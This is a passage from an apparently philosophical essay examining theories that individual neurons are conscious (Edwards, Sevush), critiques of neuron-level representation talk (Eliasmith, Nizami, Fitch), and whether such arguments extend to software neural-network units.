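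*Is Consciousness Only a Property of Individual Cells?* (Edwards, 2005) starts from the fact that we experience a thing's colour, shape and sound together. Neurons send separate signals, but a single cell can combine many of them, so Edwards concluded that the combined experience must belong to a cell. He thought it unlikely that only one special neuron was conscious, and suggested that every neuron has at least some form of sentience.

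### Patterns sent and patterns received

Edwards (2016), in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, applies similar reasoning to representation. In one sense, a flashing neon sign represents a popular drink just by sending out a pattern, but the pattern functions as a representation only if it reaches someone in the street. Edwards calls the pattern sent a representation-as-origin and the pattern received a representation-as-input. He complains that neuroscientists often say a pattern of firing represents a scene without saying what receives the pattern.

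Edwards argues that something must receive the pattern, because otherwise it couldn't affect what the animal does or says. He also relies on the standard view that each neuron is a separate unit that responds only to what happens in and immediately around it. Whatever perceives a scene must therefore receive it through its own inputs.

Edwards imagines that a scene activates 73,456 out of a million cells in the visual cortex. Perhaps only 6,228 of them send branches to any one cell in the temporal lobe, and 18,992 to a cell in the prefrontal cortex. An experimenter could chart the whole pattern, but no cell receives all of it, and thousands of cells receive different selections from it.

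The cells that stay silent matter too, because a pattern depends on which cells fire and which don't, and the total amount of firing doesn't reveal it. So the receiver needs a fixed set of places where signals can either arrive or not. A neuron has such places on its dendrites, the branching fibres that receive its inputs. Each arriving signal slightly changes the voltage at one point, and the changes can affect the cell together. Edwards finds nowhere else in the brain where this happens, so he concludes that a percept must be an input to a single cell. He compares the brain to a newspaper's readership. Thousands of people can read the same story, but each needs the full text, and a group who received one word each wouldn't learn the news.

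On Edwards's account, a cell can receive a representation of something without firing. Suppose each of 100 cells fires for a different mammal. When a dog appears, all 100 may receive signals about its legs, fur and muzzle, though only one fires. The signals represent a dog to the other 99 as well. Physiologists usually name a cell after whatever makes it fire, but for Edwards the firing shows only what the cell signals to other cells.

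Edwards and Somov (2023), in *The Case for Conscious Experience Being in Individual Neurons*, respond to the objection that one cell seems too small for a whole scene. They cite the neurobiologist Horace Barlow's estimate that an experience needs about 1,000 signals. A large cortical cell can have 50,000 inputs. If any 1,000 of them could be active at once, there would be as many possible patterns as ways to choose 1,000 inputs from 50,000, enough to encode about 7,000 bits.

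### A chorus of minds

Steven Sevush, a neurologist at the University of Miami, independently reached a similar view. In *Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness* (2005), he proposes that every neuron is separately conscious, but that most have only very simple experiences. The exceptions are certain large cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which receives signals connected with the senses, emotion and memory, and on the left side lies next to an area that controls speech. Sevush suggests that many of these cells have nearly the same rich experience at the same time. Each cell can only fire or not fire, but the pattern of cells firing together conveys the content of the experience to the rest of the brain. In his account, "a chorus of minds" produces behaviour that looks like the work of one mind.

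Sevush presents this as a hypothesis. It is easier to test than Edwards's because it implies that destroying the left lateral prefrontal cortex should end the experiences a person can report. Edwards thinks the cells that matter may be all over the brain, partly because perception survives damage to large areas of the cortex.

Even if a single cell is a subject of experience, producing a report takes many cells. Edwards and Somov illustrate this by imagining 160,000 marines in black, each holding a white banner. When someone asks who is president, each marine raises or lowers his banner according to a rule he has learned. Together the banners form a picture of the president's face, an answer no marine could give alone.

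Three units from the start of this discussion can do the same on a small scale.

| x1, x2 | ReLU(x1 − x2) | ReLU(x2 − x1) | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every unit receives both inputs, but each output carries only 0.81 of the input's 2 bits, and only the three outputs together identify the input exactly. Edwards and Sevush would expect both results.

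But the example also exposes a weakness in their case. The first unit responds the same way to three of the four inputs, so we can explain the team's accurate report without supposing that this unit distinguishes them. Edwards and Somov consider whether a neuron's signals just add up, so that their pattern doesn't matter. They reply that the combined meaning would then be nowhere, but this won't persuade anyone who doubts that the meaning has to be in one place.

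### Must everything meet in one cell?

According to Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, a real neuron does more than add its inputs. It computes a complex function of them and has roughly the processing capacity of an entire neural network model from the 1990s. This helps Edwards's case because the pattern of inputs can affect how the cell responds. But it also creates a problem for him, because if a dendritic tree works like a small network, its branches may each combine a few signals and pass on the results, so that no part of the cell receives all the signals.

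Edwards and Somov accept that some signals may combine branch by branch, but they propose that a vibration, something like a sound wave, extends through the cell's internal skeleton and responds to all the voltages in a single event. In their theory, this vibration is what has the experience. They admit nobody has shown that suitable vibrations exist in dendrites, so at this point the theory depends on speculative physics.

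The sameness task also casts doubt on whether signals have to meet at all. The last step of the three-step method receives only two values, yet the answer depends on all four objects. A system can therefore respond correctly to a whole scene even if no single part of the system receives all of it.

Edwards can answer that we don't just respond to a scene but experience its parts together. He relies openly on introspection for this. His strongest argument is that rival accounts have trouble explaining what joins the parts. Some people suggest that the brain's electrical field does, but Edwards and Somov reply that when two people embrace, the voltages on opposite sides of one brain are no more unified than those in the two people's brains. A brain-wide account must also explain why so much of what the brain processes never enters experience. These are real difficulties, but they support the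 single-cell view only if a unified experience must be a single physical event. If an experience can consist of many events in different places, as a conversation does, there is no reason to look for it in a single cell.

### The observer in the cell

A familiar objection to inner observers is that they explain nothing. If we see because something inside the brain looks at a picture, we need to explain how that thing sees, perhaps by putting another observer inside it, and so on without end. Edwards replies that this regress doesn't depend on size. If a brain can perceive without a smaller perceiver inside it, perhaps a cell can too.

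That answers the charge that cells are worse off than brains, but it doesn't explain how either perceives. Dennett's method of dividing the job among ever simpler parts could explain it. The method avoids a regress because, as he points out in an interview with Big Think, the division ends once a machine could do each part's job. Edwards can't use this method, because he holds that some cells have experiences as rich as the person's.

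Dennett later decided that he had ended the series too early and that a neuron is itself a little agent. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), he says this changed his mind about how to resist the temptation to put a "little man in the brain". He didn't mean that neurons are conscious, and in a passage quoted in Man Without Qualities' *Neuronal marketplace* (2008), he says that if they are, "then so is athlete's foot". Gesell and De Brigard (2018) see a tension, since the series was supposed to end in parts too simple to count as agents. The tension may be mild, because Dennett also treated thermostats as very simple agents, and we can explain those mechanically.

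People also object that experience seems to be single, whereas Edwards's theory implies thousands or millions of subjects in one head. He replies that none of them would notice the others, because a cell experiences only what its inputs convey, and no input conveys that other cells are receiving similar signals. Similarly, each reader of a newspaper could believe that theirs was the only copy. This answers the objection by showing that experience could seem single even if there were many subjects, but it doesn't show that there are many.

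The hardest objection is that a cell receives voltages, not scenes. Edwards says we have to accept the match between a pattern of voltages and a meaningful experience as "brute fact". He adds that moving the experience to a group of cells, or to an earlier stage of processing, wouldn't make the match any easier to explain. He is right that his opponents also lack an explanation. But he places the meaning in the input itself, which seems to have an odd consequence. Two cells in different brains could receive the same voltages, even if the signals came from the eyes in one brain and the ears in the other. If only the input matters, both cells would have the same experience, and we would need facts outside the cell to say whether it was accurate. Edwards's theory might then explain where experience occurs but not what makes it a perception of, say, a dog.

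### What the experimenter knows and the cell doesn't

In *A New Perspective on Representational Problems* (2005), Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and engineer at the University of Waterloo, gives a more modest account of what a neuron has access to. He defines a perspective as the information available to a processor from some source. A neuron can have a perspective in this sense without experiencing anything. Its perspective includes only what reaches it through the animal's senses, whereas an experimenter can also look at the stimulus.

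Experimenters usually present a known stimulus, s, and measure how likely each response, r, is. They write this probability as p(r|s). The animal has to work in the other direction, from a response to its likely cause, which requires p(s|r). Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(s|r) = p(r|s) p(s) / p(r).

Suppose a cell fires 90 per cent of the time when a face is present and 10 per cent of the time when one is not. If half the pictures in a laboratory show faces, a picture that makes the cell fire has a 90 per cent chance of showing a face. But if faces are present only 1 per cent of the time in ordinary life, the chance that a face is present when the cell fires falls to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8 per cent. The cell responds to faces in the same way in both places, but its firing is much weaker evidence of a face outside the laboratory.

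Eliasmith's main example is H1, a neuron in the blowfly that responds to movement across the visual field. Researchers recorded from it long enough to estimate how often each velocity occurred with each number of impulses. The average number of impulses, plotted against velocity, followed an S-shaped curve. The best estimate of velocity, plotted against the number of impulses, was close to a straight line. This second relationship is simpler, and it is the one the fly needs.

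Eliasmith proposes that a neuron's response represents whatever it depends on most closely, statistically, across all conditions. On this proposal, the fly neuron H1 represents velocity, and it misrepresents when a quick series of flashes creates the illusion of movement. But without some further rule, the proposal gives the wrong result, because H1 is about four connections away from the light receptors and its firing depends at least as closely on the signals that reach it directly as on anything outside the fly.

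Lance Nizami, an independent researcher, doubts that a neuron makes any such estimate. *I, NEURON* (Nizami, 2017) examines more than 90 papers that describe neurons as deciding, recognising or reporting. One author compared a neuron to a military general. Nizami argues that these scientists are describing themselves, because they record the impulses, choose a mathematical method, infer the stimulus and then credit the neuron with the result. He suggests rereading one such sentence with "graduate students or postdocs" in place of "neurons". The work he criticises includes research on flies by William Bialek, who also worked on the H1 recordings that Eliasmith uses.

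Nizami is right that people calculated the best estimate of velocity, just as Newsome's group supplied the rule that turned an MT cell's impulses into answers. Eliasmith partly agrees. He says an experimenter can't literally take the animal's perspective and can only use the information available to the animal. But Nizami goes too far when he takes such language to mean that its users believe neurons are conscious. Zheng (2021), for example, writes in *Account for Neuronal Representations from the Perspective of Neurons* that neurons "dream to fire more", but adds that they need not intend to, any more than giraffes intended to have long necks.

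Although Edwards believes that neurons are conscious, Nizami's criticism only partly applies to him. He doesn't think a cell works out what its inputs mean, so his view doesn't require it to do the experimenter's calculations. But when he says that a cell receives signals about legs, fur and a muzzle, he is using an observer's knowledge of where those signals came from.

### Cells that rearrange themselves

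In *Nano-intentionality* (2008), the biologist Tecumseh Fitch makes a different case for living cells, based on their ability to rearrange their own structure in response to damage, the distribution of nutrients or other circumstances. He regards this ability as a microscopic form of aboutness. He doesn't claim that it amounts to thought, but he thinks it is a necessary building block for thought, one that neurons have and the components of existing computers lack.

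Conscious Entities (2008), a philosophy of mind blog, illustrates the idea with amoebas, which can adapt to new circumstances, and with wounds, where cells form whatever arrangement of tissue will close the gap. Fitch limits the proposal to eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus, so Dretske's magnetic bacteria would not qualify.

Unlike an artificial unit with frozen weights, a neuron changes its synapses and the shape of its dendrites, and it stores information in chemical marks on its genes. It therefore computes a fixed function only over short periods, if at all. A unit's weights do change during training, but a separate program calculates the changes. A neuron may also die if it responds badly, a risk the unit does not face.

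It is less clear that the cell's ability to rearrange itself amounts to aboutness. The blog Conscious Entities objects that an amoeba is fit to survive only in the sense that a black cloud is fit to rain, and that we read the purpose into it. The comparison seems unfair, since the amoeba's responses exist partly because similar ones helped its ancestors survive. But that reply comes from teleosemantics, and it attributes the aboutness to natural selection rather than to the cell's ability to rearrange itself. The blog also asks what Fitch would say about a computer that simulated an amoeba molecule by molecule. He could accept that such a simulation might have aboutness, since his claim is only about existing computers.

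Some biologists build on Fitch's idea and go much further, arguing in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains* that even single-celled organisms are sentient. Edwards, however, doubts that self-maintenance has anything to do with being a subject. He thinks what matters is that many signals meet in one place, which could happen in something that never repaired or rearranged itself.

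### Where a software unit's inputs meet

Edwards says that computers contain nothing like the representations he finds in neurons. An electronic gate typically receives two signals, each on or off, so it has only four possible inputs. Edwards is discussing gates, not the units of a neural network, so applying his argument to those units requires an inference.

If a program runs a unit with 1,000 inputs, then in the simplest case the processor multiplies each input by its weight in turn and adds the product to a running total. At the last step, it adds the final product to a single number, the sum of the other 999. A faster chip does many multiplications at once, but it still usually adds the products in stages. The 1,000 inputs may all be in the computer's memory together, but on Edwards's view that would be like printing a newspaper that nobody reads, because nothing there receives them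 as a pattern.

So even if Edwards is right about neurons, his argument probably doesn't transfer to ordinary software. Calling a software unit's states "experiences" wouldn't change that. In *Using AI Methods to Evaluate a Minimal Model for Perception*, Prentner and Fields (2019) built a computer model of a network of simple agents, which they assume have yes-or-no experiences, to find out when such a network would count as a single agent. Their model can help show what follows from that assumption, but running it doesn't give the units experiences.

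Engineers could instead build the unit as an analogue circuit in which 1,000 currents flow onto one wire. The inputs would then meet physically, but the wire would respond only to their total, and Edwards thinks their pattern matters. On his view, as in integrated information theory, whether a unit perceives depends on its hardware, so two devices could compute the same function even if only one of them perceives.

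Edwards's view is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that perception depends on what a system does. If software units replaced all of Otto's neurons, he would describe the room around him as accurately as before, but Edwards would have to say that nothing in his head was seeing it.
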